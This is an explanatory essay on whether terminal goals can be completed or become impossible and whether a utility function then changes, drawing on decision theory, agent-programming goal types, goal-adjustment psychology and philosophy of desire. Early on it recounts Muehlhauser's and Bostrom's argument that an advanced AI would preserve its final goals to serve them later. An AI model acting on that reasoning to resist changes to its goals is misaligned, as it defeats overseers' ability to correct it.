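# Can a terminal goal be finished, or become impossible, and does the utility function then change?

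## What is a terminal goal, and what does it mean for a utility function to stay fixed?

A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Philosophers also call it a final end, and they contrast it with an instrumental goal, which the agent wants only because it helps to bring about something else. Writers on ideally rational agents usually represent an agent's terminal goals with a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, and they assume that the function never changes. People may not have fixed goals like this. A runner who has won the race she trained for, or who has grown too old to win it, tends to take up something else. She may now value different things, or she may value the same things as before but have nothing left to do about winning that race.

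In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, who ran a research institute on AI safety, and Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University, disagreed about whether an intelligent machine's goals would change. Wang wrote that any intelligent machine will be adaptive, so the goals it actively pursues will keep changing with its experience. Muehlhauser accepted this only for instrumental goals. He replied that an advanced machine would have a reason to preserve its final goals because, as Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will*, an agent is more likely to serve its present goals in the future if it still has them then.

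One of the two readers agreed with Muehlhauser. This reader argued that a student may give up a doctorate to start a business because some higher goal favours the change, but an agent has no higher goal by which to judge a terminal goal. The agent can only judge the goal by the goal's own standard, and by that standard it will almost always rank highest. The reader made an exception for odd cases, such as an agent whose utility function is a wish to have some other utility function. The other reader called this simplistic, arguing that people abandon terminal goals once they have satisfied them. Seventy-year-olds, for example, do not worry much about "Forge A Career". This reader added that people also abandon terminal goals that seem unsatisfiable.

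These comments are about slightly different things. The claim that nothing stands above a terminal goal means that an agent has no reason to prefer another terminal goal to its own. The seventy-year-old has stopped pursuing a goal, but she may have done so without any reason to prefer another. Whether she is a counterexample depends on what a terminal goal is and what it takes for one to change.

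### Ends, means and whole histories

Ordinary English uses the verb "want" for both means and ends. In the essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, the early AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a man who says that he wants to give his sister penicillin and that he wants to save her life. He wants her survival for its own sake, but he wants her to have the penicillin only because he expects it to cure her pneumonia. If he came to believe that the drug would kill her, he would fight just as hard to keep it from her.

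Yudkowsky then raises a difficulty for his own definition. If saving the sister would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, the brother would not save her, so his wish does seem to depend on consequences. Yudkowsky responds by no longer treating her survival as an outcome that leads to further outcomes. In his formal version, an outcome includes everything that happens, so it is a history, a complete course of events from start to end, rather than the state of the world at one moment. "She recovers and the Earth survives" is one outcome and "she recovers and the Earth perishes" is another, and the brother can rank them differently while still caring about her for her own sake. A terminal goal is then something whose presence in itself makes a history better in the agent's view, though other things in that history may outweigh it.

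The formal version also explains how instrumental goals come and go. Let the sister's survival have a utility of 1 and her death a utility of 0. She has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it. Expected utility is the sum of the utilities, each multiplied by its probability, so giving the drug scores 0.9 and withholding it scores 0.3. If the brother learns that he had the facts backwards, he swaps the probabilities and withholds the drug, but the utilities stay the same. We therefore can't infer from a change in instrumental goals alone that his values have changed.

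Human terminal goals are harder to identify. In *Terminal Value*, a wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum, JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek describe a student who works for good grades only to get a job, which is his terminal value. They add that a value may be terminal only relative to the means that serve it, and may itself serve a higher value. This is probably true of most people's jobs, and perhaps of the seventy-year-old's career. They also doubt whether the concept fits human beings, since people appear to adopt different values at different points in life. If that doubt is right, retired workers are poor evidence against a claim about terminal goals. But it would not support the assumption that the utility function stays fixed, because an agent without clear terminal goals does not keep them.

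### Where the numbers come from

The numbers in a utility function represent preferences between gambles. In 1926 Frank Ramsey proposed using these preferences to measure utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed the method in 1944, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates it with three holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. From that order alone, we can't tell whether she finds Bangkok nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. So we offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and we adjust the chance of Cardiff until she has no preference. Suppose this happens at a chance of 3/4. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have the same utility as the lottery, which is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed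 that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility whenever its preferences over lotteries satisfy a short list of conditions. For instance, the agent can compare any two options, and if it prefers C to B and B to A, it prefers C to A.

The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. We could multiply each utility by 4 and add 1, which would give Amsterdam 1, Bangkok 4 and Cardiff 5. She would still choose Bangkok over an even chance of Amsterdam or Cardiff. On the old scale, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 and the gamble has an expected utility of 1/2. On the new scale, Bangkok has 4 and the gamble has 3. In general, adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying every utility by the same positive number, changes no choice between gambles.

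If only Cardiff's utility changes, from 1 to 2, she still ranks the cities in the same order, but the even gamble now has an expected utility of 1, so she now prefers it to Bangkok. An agent's utility function can therefore change even when its ranking of certain outcomes does not.

Utility is a number that measures how strongly an agent pursues one thing relative to the other things it pursues, not a substance the agent tries to collect. In an example from the LessWrong entry *utility function*, someone who pursues chocolate ice cream does not pursue it as a way of getting utility. Likewise, a person who finishes a goal has not stored up some utility and does not then go looking for more of it.

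Suppose a climber wants, for its own sake, to stand once on the summit of a particular mountain. She may reach the summit and come home safely, stay at home all her life, or die on the slopes before reaching the top. Suppose also that the successful climb has utility 1, the death has utility 0, and she is indifferent between staying at home and a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of death. Staying at home then has utility 0.9. She sets out when her guide puts the chance of success at 95 per cent, but stays at home when an avalanche forecast lowers it to 80 per cent. Her decision changes because her beliefs about the risk change, while her utility function stays the same.

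A climber's utility function does change if, without learning anything new, she becomes unwilling to climb with less than a 99 per cent chance of success. Staying at home now has utility 0.99 for her. No rescaling turns 0, 0.9 and 1 into 0, 0.99 and 1, so this is a real change in the utility function. A utility function stays fixed, then, as long as the agent keeps ranking the same gambles over the same complete histories in the same way. Her beliefs may change, and so may the list of histories that she can still bring about.

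### Which goals can come to an end

Programmers of software agents have to specify when a goal ends, because a program needs a condition for stopping, so they have sorted goals into types. *Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) reviewed the types in common use and proposed a single scheme for how an agent adopts, pursues and drops goals. In *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming*, the same researchers say that most of the literature deals with achievement goals and some of it with maintenance goals. They write further types as formulas of linear temporal logic, a notation for claims about what holds at some moment, or at every moment, in a course of events.

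An achievement goal, such as reaching a summit, is a goal that something come about at least once. It has the form "at some moment, p". A maintenance goal, such as staying healthy, is a goal that a condition keep holding, and has the form "at every moment, p". One event can meet an achievement goal, and nothing that happens afterwards can change the fact that it was met. One event can also make a maintenance goal fail permanently, as a single illness does to the goal of never falling ill, but no single event can complete the goal, because the condition might always fail at the next moment. A maintenance goal with an end date, such as staying healthy until eighty, does run out, but meeting it requires staying healthy for the whole period.

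A maximising goal is to have as much of something as possible. The usual example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine whose terminal value is the number of paperclips in its collection. Each additional paperclip makes the history better by the machine's standard, and no number of paperclips completes the goal. Of the three kinds of goal, only an achievement goal can be finished by a single event.

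Discussions of whether agents keep their terminal goals tend not to separate these kinds of goal. Muehlhauser, arguing that we could predict a superintelligent machine from its final goals, imagined one whose only final goal is to play through the game Super Mario Bros within thirty minutes, and he was confident that it would succeed. This is an achievement goal with a deadline, so after thirty minutes the machine has either met it or missed it for good. The argument that the machine should preserve the goal so as to serve it better in future doesn't obviously apply after that point.

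The wording of a goal also matters a lot. "Climb this mountain" is an achievement goal, "remain an active mountaineer" is a maintenance goal, and "climb as many mountains as possible" is a maximising goal. A climber might give any of the three when asked what she wants out of life, and she may not know which she means until after she has reached the summit and come back down.

### Finished, dormant and dropped

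Suppose the climber's goal really is to stand on this summit at least once. If she gets there, the goal is finished, and nothing she does later, including climbing the mountain again, can change how fully she has met it.

Suppose instead that she breaks her ankle in the spring. She puts her boots away and spends the season on other things, but she would go if she could, and she expects to go next year. Her goal is dormant, meaning that she still has it but does not act on it, because acting would achieve too little at present. Programmers also design agents with dormant goals. In *Suspending and Resuming Tasks in BDI Agents* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2008), an agent regularly reviews its goals and may suspend some of them for a time. (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, the three kinds of attitude the program represents.) *Operational Behaviour for Executing, Suspending,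 and Aborting Goals in BDI Agent Systems*, by the same group, treats suspending a goal and dropping it as different operations. An observer who watched the agent only during the pause might not be able to tell which had happened.

A dropped goal is one that the agent no longer has, although she neither met it nor found it impossible. The climber's ankle heals, the weather is good and the guide is free, but she no longer cares about the mountain and would be indifferent to reaching the summit even if it took no effort.

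None of these descriptions fits the case where an eruption destroys the top of the mountain before she has climbed it. She has not finished the goal, and she has not dropped it in the sense just given, since she would still choose to reach the summit if it existed. Her goal resembles a dormant one, except that no improvement in her circumstances will ever make it active again. Theories of desire and of intention differ on whether she still has the goal.

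### Three things that "the goal changed" can mean

When people say that someone's goal has changed, they may mean that her behaviour has changed. Yudkowsky describes a man who pockets his car keys to drive out for chocolate, then hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate in the shop. He takes the keys out again and orders a chocolate pizza. His behaviour has changed, but his goal is still to get chocolate.

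They may instead be talking about her aim, meaning what she is trying to do. The climber who has come down from the summit and taken up the cello has stopped trying to climb the mountain at all, whereas the man with the keys was still trying to get his chocolate by another route.

Or they may mean her ranking of whole histories, and this is the sense in which a changed goal is a changed utility function. Her goal has then changed only if she now ranks complete courses of events differently. For instance, she may once have thought a life with the climb in it better than an otherwise similar life without it, and now think them equally good.

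Behaviour is weak evidence of how someone ranks outcomes. The climber with the broken ankle and the climber who has lost interest both stay home for the summer, though only the first still wants to climb. A woman who has stopped caring about the summit may still go because she promised her climbing partner. Arbital's *Utility function* points out that even a full record of someone's choices may fit several utility functions. The agent may also not represent any of them explicitly.

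Part of the apparent disagreement between Wang and Muehlhauser comes from their using "goal" in different senses. Wang spoke of the goals a system actively pursues, which are aims, while Muehlhauser spoke of final goals, which belong to the ranking. A system could change its aims every day and keep the same ranking. But Wang also held that the goals a system derives from its initial ones need not follow from them logically, and that the initial goals may lose their dominance in its decisions. If so, the system's ranking could change along with its aims, and he and Muehlhauser do disagree.

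The seventy-year-old divides the two commenters in a similar way. She no longer works at building a career or aims to build one. The commenter who brought her up took this to show that a terminal goal can disappear. The commenter who thought terminal goals secure could answer that she still ranks a life with a good career above a life without one, as she did at twenty-five, and that she has already had hers. The question is whether an agent that changes what it does, or what it is trying to do, must also change how it ranks whole courses of events. If so, every agent that finishes a terminal goal and moves on has changed its utility function. If not, an agent can finish one goal after another, or give them up as hopeless, while its utility function stays the same.

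## Do people's final ends lapse when they are achieved or fail?

The seventy-year-old who has stopped worrying about forging a career may never have wanted one for its own sake. If at twenty-five she wanted a career only for the income and standing it would bring, she has no more use for one now that she has a pension and a good name, and she has not lost a terminal goal. If she did want a career for its own sake, she may have finished the goal and kept the same values, or her values may have changed since she was twenty-five.

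She might spend her mornings in the garden in any of these cases. To tell them apart, we have to ask how she would respond to situations she isn't in.

Suppose someone had offered her, at twenty-five, a private income and the respect of her neighbours on condition that she never practise. If the career was only a means to those things, she would have lost nothing by accepting. If she wanted it for its own sake, she might still have accepted, but she would have thought she was giving something up. Her behaviour at seventy is weaker evidence of why she wanted the career. If her pension fund collapsed and she went looking for commissions, we would learn that she now needs the money, but she might also want the work for its own sake.

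It is harder to tell a finished goal from a change of values, because she would turn down a new job in either case. It is more useful to ask which past she would like to have had. Suppose she wakes in hospital with no memory of her adult life, and the nurse has two files but doesn't know which is hers. One describes a woman who designed buildings for forty years, the other a woman who never got beyond her first job. Both women were equally healthy, comfortable and popular. If she hopes the first file is hers, she still ranks the two lives as she did at twenty-five, though philosophers disagree about whether she still has the desire. If she doesn't mind which is hers, but would have minded at twenty-five, her values have changed. We would need a record from when she was twenty-five to know that she would have minded, since people may misremember what they used to want.

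Some of her classmates will have wanted a career just as much and never had one. Her success probably ended her concern if they still mind having missed out, but probably didn't if they also stopped caring at about seventy.

Psychologists have often asked the less specific question of how important a goal is to someone now. Florida Tech's *Age & Goals* summarises a Swiss study in which people aged 18 to 92 rated the importance and attainability of life goals, with follow-ups after two and four years. Younger people gave higher ratings to work, status and personal growth, while older people rated social goals higher. This fits the career example. But a retired architect may rate work goals as unimportant only because she doesn't plan to do any more work, which could be true whether she had finished or changed her mind. The oldest and youngest people in the study also grew up decades apart,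 so they may have had different priorities even at the same age.

People's circumstances change as they age, so when older people want different things, part of the reason may be a change in what they can still do rather than in what they value. In a review of how goals shift over adult life, Hennecke, Brandstaetter and Oettingen (2021) point out that someone who develops arthritis or loses a spouse in her mid-fifties may face the same challenges as a seventy-year-old in that position.

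Success doesn't usually make people stop, either. In *How much do people revise their goals*, Theobald and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 studies and found that people raise their goals after success and lower them after failure. The gap between goal and performance had a correlation of 0.51 with how far people moved the goal (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one). For example, an architect who wins a small commission tries for a larger one. If she wanted each commission for its own sake, she has finished one terminal goal and adopted another. If she wanted all along to be as good an architect as possible, the commissions were steps towards that maximising goal, which never changed.

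She may also have wanted to *be* an architect, which psychologists call an identity goal. Gollwitzer (2018), in *The Goal Concept*, argues that nobody ever fully attains such a goal, because being a scientist or a great father is a lifelong endeavour. People nevertheless ease off when they feel they have attained it. In one experiment, he and two colleagues gave people who wanted to be "green" feedback on their purchases of green products. Those who received positive feedback then recycled less than those who received negative feedback, and people who received none fell in between. The people who recycled less hadn't finished being green, and presumably still valued it. The retired architect could be in a similar state, content because she can look back on forty years of buildings and feel sure that she is an architect. Gollwitzer's theory also predicts that people look for ways to display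 an identity when something puts it in doubt, so if a dinner guest suggests that she was never a real architect and she goes to fetch her drawings, she probably still cares about being one.

### Ends that success uses up

The philosopher Kieran Setiya thinks success can be a problem even for someone whose values have not changed. *The Midlife Crisis* (Setiya 2014) describes a person whose projects succeed but whose life still seems empty to her. She knows she has good reason to look after the people she loves and to do her job well, but achieving one thing after another doesn't seem to be enough.

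Setiya's main historical case is John Stuart Mill, who had a breakdown at twenty. Mill wanted to reform the world, but he realised that he would not be happy even if all the reforms he hoped for came about at once. On one reading that Setiya develops, Mill's life consisted of putting bad things right, which gave him no idea of what would be worth doing afterwards. Wordsworth's poems helped him because the pleasure he took in them had nothing to do with struggle. Setiya finds some truth in this diagnosis but prefers a more general one.

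Setiya divides activities into telic and atelic, from the Greek *telos*, meaning goal. A telic activity, such as writing an essay, aims at an end point and is over once it gets there. An atelic activity, such as going for walks, has no end point, so you can stop doing it but can't complete it. Setiya told MIT News, for *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis*, that parenting, reading and spending time with friends are also atelic. *The Midlife Crisis* traces the crisis to ends that we can exhaust. Someone who cares only about telic activities spends her life trying to finish the things that give it meaning. Setiya's remedy is to value atelic activities as well, which need not mean giving up projects. *The Meaning of Life; or, How to Avoid the Midlife Crisis*, a summary of his argument, highlights his advice to solve problems in order to be at work, rather than work only to solve them.

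Forging a career is telic, while practising architecture is atelic, and a person can do both over the same forty years. If the seventy-year-old wanted only to forge a career, she has done it. If she loved practising for its own sake, she stopped when she retired without completing a goal. So if she doesn't miss it, the reason can't be that she achieved her goal. Either something else she values now outweighs it, or she values it less than she did.

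An atelic activity is a bit like a maintenance goal, but someone who likes walking for its own sake doesn't fail at anything when she stops.

Setiya's remedy protects people only from exhausting their ends through success. A bad hip can still stop someone from walking, and people get bored with it. His account also doesn't imply that a telic end loses its value once someone has completed it. The writer in a midlife crisis may be very glad that she wrote her book. She is troubled because she no longer has it to write, and that can happen without any change in how she ranks whole lives.

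### When nothing is left to want

Bernard Williams discussed a more extreme example in "The Makropulos Case" (1973). Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, took an elixir that has kept her forty-two for three hundred years. She has become bored, cold and indifferent to everything. She refuses another dose and dies.

Williams observed that someone who expects to be alive tomorrow wants not to have toothache, but that this desire gives her no reason to stay alive. A desire to finish a book or see her children grow up does give her a reason, because she has to be alive for it to come true. Williams called such desires categorical, and Elina's have run out. He argued that in an endless life the same would happen to anyone with a settled character, because she finds only certain things worth doing and will eventually have done them all. She could escape by acquiring a new character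 with new desires, but then it is unclear why she should look forward to that future, because it wouldn't serve any of her present aims.

Williams's two possibilities correspond to two ways final ends can lapse. A woman whose character never changes runs out of ends by achieving them, while a woman who keeps finding new ends does so by changing her values. The first woman may become indifferent without changing how she ranks histories. She may have thought from the start that three centuries of life would be enough, in which case she has lived as long as she ever wanted to.

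John Martin Fischer replied to Williams in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) by distinguishing pleasures that exhaust themselves from pleasures that people can repeat. Someone who climbs a mountain once to prove that she can may have no wish to climb it again. After enjoying music, good food or sex, people don't usually want more straight away, but they do after a while, so a life with enough variety of such pleasures need not become boring. Some of these activities are atelic in Setiya's sense, but a meal has an end point and people still want dinner the next day. An end can therefore survive success because it is repeatable, as well as because it is impossible to complete.

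Setiya also doubts that eternal life would be against our interests, though he thinks it would not help with a midlife crisis, since it would only give people more projects. Nobody has evidence about how people would feel after three hundred years. But Fischer's reply is convincing for lives of ordinary length, since many people still enjoy music at eighty. If Fischer is right, a final end does not always lapse when it is satisfied.

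### Giving up goals that are out of reach

Psychologists have studied failed goals more directly than achieved ones. *Adaptive Self-Regulation of Unattainable Goals* (Carsten Wrosch, Michael Scheier and colleagues, 2003) reports three questionnaire studies, of 115 undergraduates, 120 younger and older adults, and 45 parents, some of whom had a child with cancer. Participants rated how they usually react when they have to stop pursuing an important goal, including how easily they reduce their effort and let the goal go (disengagement) and how readily they find other goals to pursue (reengagement). People who found either of these easier tended to report greater well-being, though the link between one and well-being could depend on the other. These results don't establish that letting go makes people happier, because happier people may just find it easier to let go.

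In 2020, Barlow, Wrosch and McGrath published a meta-analysis of many such studies, covering 7,241 people. Well-being had a correlation of 0.08 with disengagement and 0.19 with reengagement. Both correlations are small. The two traits are associated with less than 1 per cent and about 4 per cent of the variation in well-being, respectively. Taking up new goals seems to matter more for well-being than letting go of old ones.

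Riddell and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes of goal adjustment*, collected 1,421 effect sizes from 235 studies with 281 samples. They examined what leads to three tendencies, and what happens afterwards: disengagement, reengagement and general flexibility about goals. Each tendency had its own combination of predictors and was associated with different outcomes. They rated the evidence as low to moderate because most studies measured everything at one time, results varied widely between studies, and journals may have published positive findings more readily. An earlier meta-analysis of 28,145 people, which they cite, found a correlation of 0.32 between well-being and "accommodative coping", a broader habit of adjusting one's preferences and standards to circumstances.

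None of these figures separates final ends from means. According to Riddell and colleagues, 64 per cent of the effects for disengagement and 77 per cent of those for reengagement came from the questionnaire that Wrosch's group introduced in 2003. Its items concern important goals in general. A student who gives up on medical school may have wanted to be a doctor for its own sake, to relieve suffering, or to please her parents. She could give the same answers in each case, although she would have given up on a final end only in the first.

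In the nearest thing to a test, Riddell and colleagues report that people find it harder to disengage from goals they pursue autonomously, meaning out of interest or because the goal fits their idea of themselves, than from goals they pursue under pressure. This could suggest that final ends are harder to give up, but only indirectly, because people can pursue means autonomously too. A student who wants to relieve suffering may learn anatomy willingly, and drop it at once if she finds a better way to help. And although we might expect people to hold final ends autonomously, a final end may feel like a burden to the person who has it.

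Researchers do recognise the distinction in their theories. Riddell and colleagues list three ways in which someone can reengage after a failure: she can find another means to the same higher goal, form a new higher goal, or settle for a reduced version of the old one. Only someone who finds another means has clearly kept her end. Accounts of accommodative coping also include changing the priority of one's values, which would change the ranking of histories if people really do it. The theories also allow for a person who stops trying but still cares about the goal, and they predict that she will be worse off for it.

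To find out how often each of these happens, researchers would have to ask people about the goals they gave up. Take a violinist who loses the use of her hand and becomes a teacher. Researchers could ask whether she would go back to performing if a surgeon could repair the hand, but after ten years she might say no because she doesn't want to abandon her pupils. They would also have to ask whether she thinks her life would have been better without the injury. If she does, she probably still ranks lives as she did before. If she doesn't, her values may have changed, or she may have found that teaching gives her what she had wanted from the violin.

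Even then, her answers might mislead. Holding, Moore and colleagues (2022) observe that parents, teachers and coaches tell us from an early age that persevering is worthwhile, whatever the goal. Someone who gave up a goal because she lost interest may therefore prefer to say that circumstances forced her to.

The research supports the commenter who said that people abandon goals that seem unsatisfiable, if "abandon" means "stop trying". It doesn't show whether people also stop valuing their final ends, so it doesn't support the assumption that human terminal goals are stable. It also doesn't show when people should give up. Riddell told Curtin University that the next step is to find out when to persist and when to change course.

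### Goals that come with conditions

Lukas Gloor, who writes about ethics, defines final ends more strictly. He says a life goal is something a person wants for its own sake and pursues strategically. The person looks for better ways to achieve it, cares about it in every part of life, and tries not to lose it. People pursue what he calls a life plan in a more limited way, usually because it meets some need. One of his examples is a successful academic career, which may satisfy someone's curiosity and need for status. If most careers are like this, the architect's was probably a means.

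Gloor accepts that people sometimes replace one life goal with another, but says this is a failure by the standard of the old goal. He expects such a replacement to leave a break in a person's biography, so that she may later say her past self feels like a different person. A change of life plan is more likely to look like a step in her development. We could therefore ask the architect whether she recognises herself in the ambitious young woman she used to be. Her answer would be weak evidence, since values that drift slowly over forty years may leave no noticeable break.

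Gloor argues that someone with a life goal can let go of it, and gives the example of a person whose life goal is a relationship and whose partner is 99.99 per cent likely to have died in a plane crash. She need not spend the rest of her life searching islands for her partner. Her goal can include a fallback aim, such as living in a way that would honour her partner's memory.

If the fallback was part of what she cared about all along, she still has the same goal when she calls off the search. She has learned that her partner is dead, and she is doing what she would always have thought best in that situation. But if she used to think that nothing could matter to her after her partner's death, and came to care about honouring the memory only while grieving, then her values have changed. She might behave identically after the crash in either case, so we would have to know what she thought before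 it to tell whether her values changed.

One of Gloor's readers suggested that life goals might generally carry implicit conditions for abandoning or replacing them, but added that some conditions, such as "Pursue X until I don't feel like it anymore", would turn a goal into an unambitious whim. This seems right. The condition in the plane crash case is about the partner, while the whim's condition is about the wanting itself. Someone whose goal expires whenever she loses interest has no reason to resist losing interest, and resisting it is part of what Gloor means by having a life goal.

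Changes of mind after reflection are harder to classify. Another reader pointed out that most people wouldn't object to changing their goals after honest thought, or after falling in love with someone whose conversation gradually persuaded them. Gloor replied that a goal could allow for changes brought about in reasonable ways and still be a life goal. A clause like that refers to the person's future attitudes, as the whim does, but it doesn't allow the goal to change through just any loss of interest. The first reader doubted that anyone could draw a sharp line here, and asked when we can still say that someone values a thing terminally if she is allowed to stop valuing it.

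The architect's goal may have had a simpler unstated condition. If someone had asked her at twenty-five whether she hoped to still be building a career at seventy, she would probably have said no, because she wanted a working life of the usual length. In that case, she can lose interest in building a career around the time she retires without any change in what she values.

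## What separates a satisfied desire from an abandoned one?

A retired architect of seventy may be glad that she had a career in architecture, but it would be odd for her to say that she wants one. A classmate who lost interest in architecture at thirty doesn't want one either. We would normally say that the architect got what she wanted and that her classmate gave it up. Some philosophers think that both women's desires have ended, though in different ways, while others think that only the classmate's has.

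### Does success end a desire?

In Plato's *Symposium* (200a–e), Socrates persuades the poet Agathon that people desire only what they lack. A healthy man may say that he wants to be healthy, but Socrates takes him to mean that he wants to stay healthy, since he doesn't yet have his future health. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, count this view among the dogmas of the philosophy of desire. Their example is a person who wants to climb Mount Etna, and whose desire ends as soon as she has climbed it.

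Federico Lauria defends a version of the view, which he calls the death of desire principle. He writes in *The ‘Guise of the Ought-to-Be’* (2017) that a desire ceases to exist once the person represents what she desired as actual, for instance by coming to believe that she has it. He imagines that Sam wants to see Niagara Falls and that Mary takes him there. While they are looking at the water, Sam says, "I want to see Niagara Falls." Mary is baffled, because he is already seeing them. Sam might want to continue seeing the Falls, but Lauria counts that as a different desire.

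On this principle, believing that a desire is satisfied ends it, even if the belief is false. Suppose the climber reaches a false summit in fog, takes it for the real one and goes home. Her desire to stand on the summit has ended, but she hasn't finished her goal, because she has never stood there. If she instead stands on the real summit but takes it for a lower top, she has finished her goal without knowing it and still wants to get there.

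The simplest explanation of why a belief would end a desire comes from the theory that a desire is a disposition to act, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes as the most widely held. In a common version, wanting something means being disposed to do whatever you believe is likely to bring it about. Sam can't bring about his seeing the Falls if he is already looking at them.

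Lauria rejects this explanation because of a case involving time travel. Othello believes that he has just drunk a gin and tonic and that he can go back in time. He may be disposed to go back and have that same drink, yet Lauria thinks he no longer desires it. Few people will have firm intuitions about what a would-be time traveller desires, so the case is weak evidence against the simpler explanation.

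Lauria's own explanation is that to desire something is to represent it as what ought to be. He points out that it sounds wrong to say "Sam ought to answer this question now" if Sam has just answered it, because the obligation ended when he met it. If desire works this way, and to believe something is to represent it as being so, then wanting something and believing that you have it should clash in the same way.

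Lauria admits apparent exceptions to the principle. Someone can want to treat others with respect while believing that she already does, and people who treat others with respect are still supposed to do so. He thinks the same may be true of any desire for something general or undated. These exceptions could be compatible with his theory, which requires only that desires behave as norms do. The principle is therefore most plausible for desires for one-off events, such as a first ascent, which are also what achievement goals aim at.

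### What remains afterwards

In a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's collection, Graham Oddie argues that to desire something is for it to appear good to us. Things can go on appearing good after we get them, so he needs an answer to the death of desire principle.

His main case is a woman called Héloise, who begins with no idea whether God exists but strongly prefers that God exist. She reads Anselm's ontological argument, which convinces her, and she is deeply satisfied. Later she reads an argument from the existence of evil, decides that Anselm was wrong and that there is no God, and feels frustrated. Her belief changes twice, but she prefers God's existence throughout.

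Oddie calls this preference a thin desire, which is just preferring that something be so rather than not. If a person also feels uncertain whether it is or will be so, she has a prospective desire, the kind that can lead to action. Her desire is satisfied if she becomes certain that it is so, and frustrated if she becomes certain that it isn't. Héloise has had a prospective, a satisfied and a frustrated desire, and the thin desire was part of each.

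The case is useful because Héloise can't affect whether God exists. Her preference doesn't show in what she does, but it explains why one book pleased her and the next upset her. If her desire had ended when she read Anselm, she would have needed a new one with the same object by the time she lost her faith. It is simpler to suppose that something lasted. Lauria can agree with that, because he thinks desires rest on positive evaluations, and that we can evaluate something positively while believing we have it. On his view, Héloise's positive evaluation of God's existence lasted while her desire came and went.

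Oddie also imagines that Hillary Clinton wins the 2016 election. She stops campaigning and would not say that she still wants to become the first female president, but she could say that she is now what she most wanted to be. Her prospective desire ended when the result was certain, but her preference for being president survived.

Someone who lost the preference as well would be in a very different state, and Oddie thinks she would probably be disappointed. A climber might reach the summit of a mountain and wonder why she ever wanted to climb it. She has done what she set out to do, but by Oddie's definition she has no satisfied desire, because she no longer prefers having climbed the mountain to not having climbed it. The definition also distinguishes the architect from her classmate, since only the architect still prefers a life with the career in it.

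Alonzo Fyfe (2018), in *On Desire 2018. Part 11*, objects to the principle with more everyday examples. A person who isn't in pain is still averse to it, and a person afraid of deep water still fears it on dry land. Comfortable people take care to stay comfortable because they are averse to pain.

Socrates could reply that these people want to be free of pain later, which they can't yet be sure of. In a later post, *On Desire 2018. Part 28* (2018), Fyfe rejects Lauria's similar argument about Sam. It would be just as strange for Sam to say, before he arrived, that he wanted to continue seeing the Falls. Fyfe concludes that Sam has a single desire, which we describe differently before and after he arrives. He adds that if Sam first glimpsed the water and immediately asked about lunch, Mary would wonder whether he had wanted to see it at all. Fyfe similarly says that Clinton's desire shifts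 from making something true to keeping it true.

This is a good account of maintenance goals, but a finished achievement goal leaves nothing to keep true. A patient may want to feel no pain during an operation on Tuesday. On Wednesday she has no reason to take precautions against that pain, though she may be very glad that the operation didn't hurt. Her gladness suggests that her preference has survived, as Héloise's did. Her aversion to pain alone doesn't show this, because someone who avoids hot stoves may care only about future pain.

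Fyfe accepts that some desires fade. A year after visiting the Falls, Sam has the chance to go back and suggests the Pyramids instead, because he has already seen the Falls. But he may have wanted to see them only once. If so, he can turn down the second trip and still be as glad as ever that he made the first.

### Does separating wanting from preferring settle the dispute?

Philosophers often distinguish standing desires from occurrent ones, a distinction easily confused with Oddie's. A desire is occurrent while it plays some part in a person's mind, and standing the rest of the time. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ben wants new skates for two or three months before he gets any, but his desire is a standing one for most of that time.

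This distinction doesn't help with Sam. He may think of nothing but the Falls while he looks at them, so his desire is both occurrent and satisfied, whereas Ben's is usually neither. Whether a desire is active at the moment doesn't depend on whether its owner thinks she has got what she wanted.

Oddie's distinction between prospective and thin desires is better because it allows both sides to be partly right. A prospective desire requires uncertainty, so it always ends once its owner becomes certain that she has succeeded, but a thin desire can continue. We can't tell from the definitions whether a particular person still has the preference, as the architect may and the disappointed climber doesn't. We can only find out by asking questions like the one about the two hospital files.

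Lauria could also refuse to call a preference a desire once the person who has it believes it is satisfied. Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker draw the boundary elsewhere. Fyfe's *On Desire 2018. Part 20* (2018) explains their view that we merely wish for things, rather than desire them, when no intentional action can change them. Fyfe counts wishes as desires and compares the disagreement to the one about whether Pluto is a planet.

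Whether the climber whose mountain lost its top in an eruption still desires to reach the summit depends partly on how we use the word "desire". In Oddie's terms, she has a frustrated desire. Lauria should also say she still has the desire, since she doesn't believe she got what she wanted, and he thinks it a mistake to discard a desire just because it can't be satisfied. Döring and Eker would say she only wishes she could reach the summit. All of them could agree that she ranks a life with the climb above a similar life without it.

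A utility function represents the ranking, so Oddie's distinction shows that success need not change the function. The architect's prospective desire has ended, but if she still has the thin desire, she compares whole histories just as she did at twenty-five. Oddie says that decision theory has incorporated the death of desire principle, but decision theorists disagree about how much value to give something an agent already knows to be true.

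### Desires that are conditional on themselves

A person is sometimes no worse off for losing a desire without satisfying it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described some desires as "implicitly conditional on their own persistence". One of his examples, discussed in Shaw's *Desire and Satisfaction* (2019), is wanting to go swimming when the moon rises. If you no longer want to swim by then, you have no reason to do it. Parfit contrasted this with the desire that someone's life go well, and with a person's desire that her estate go to charity after her death.

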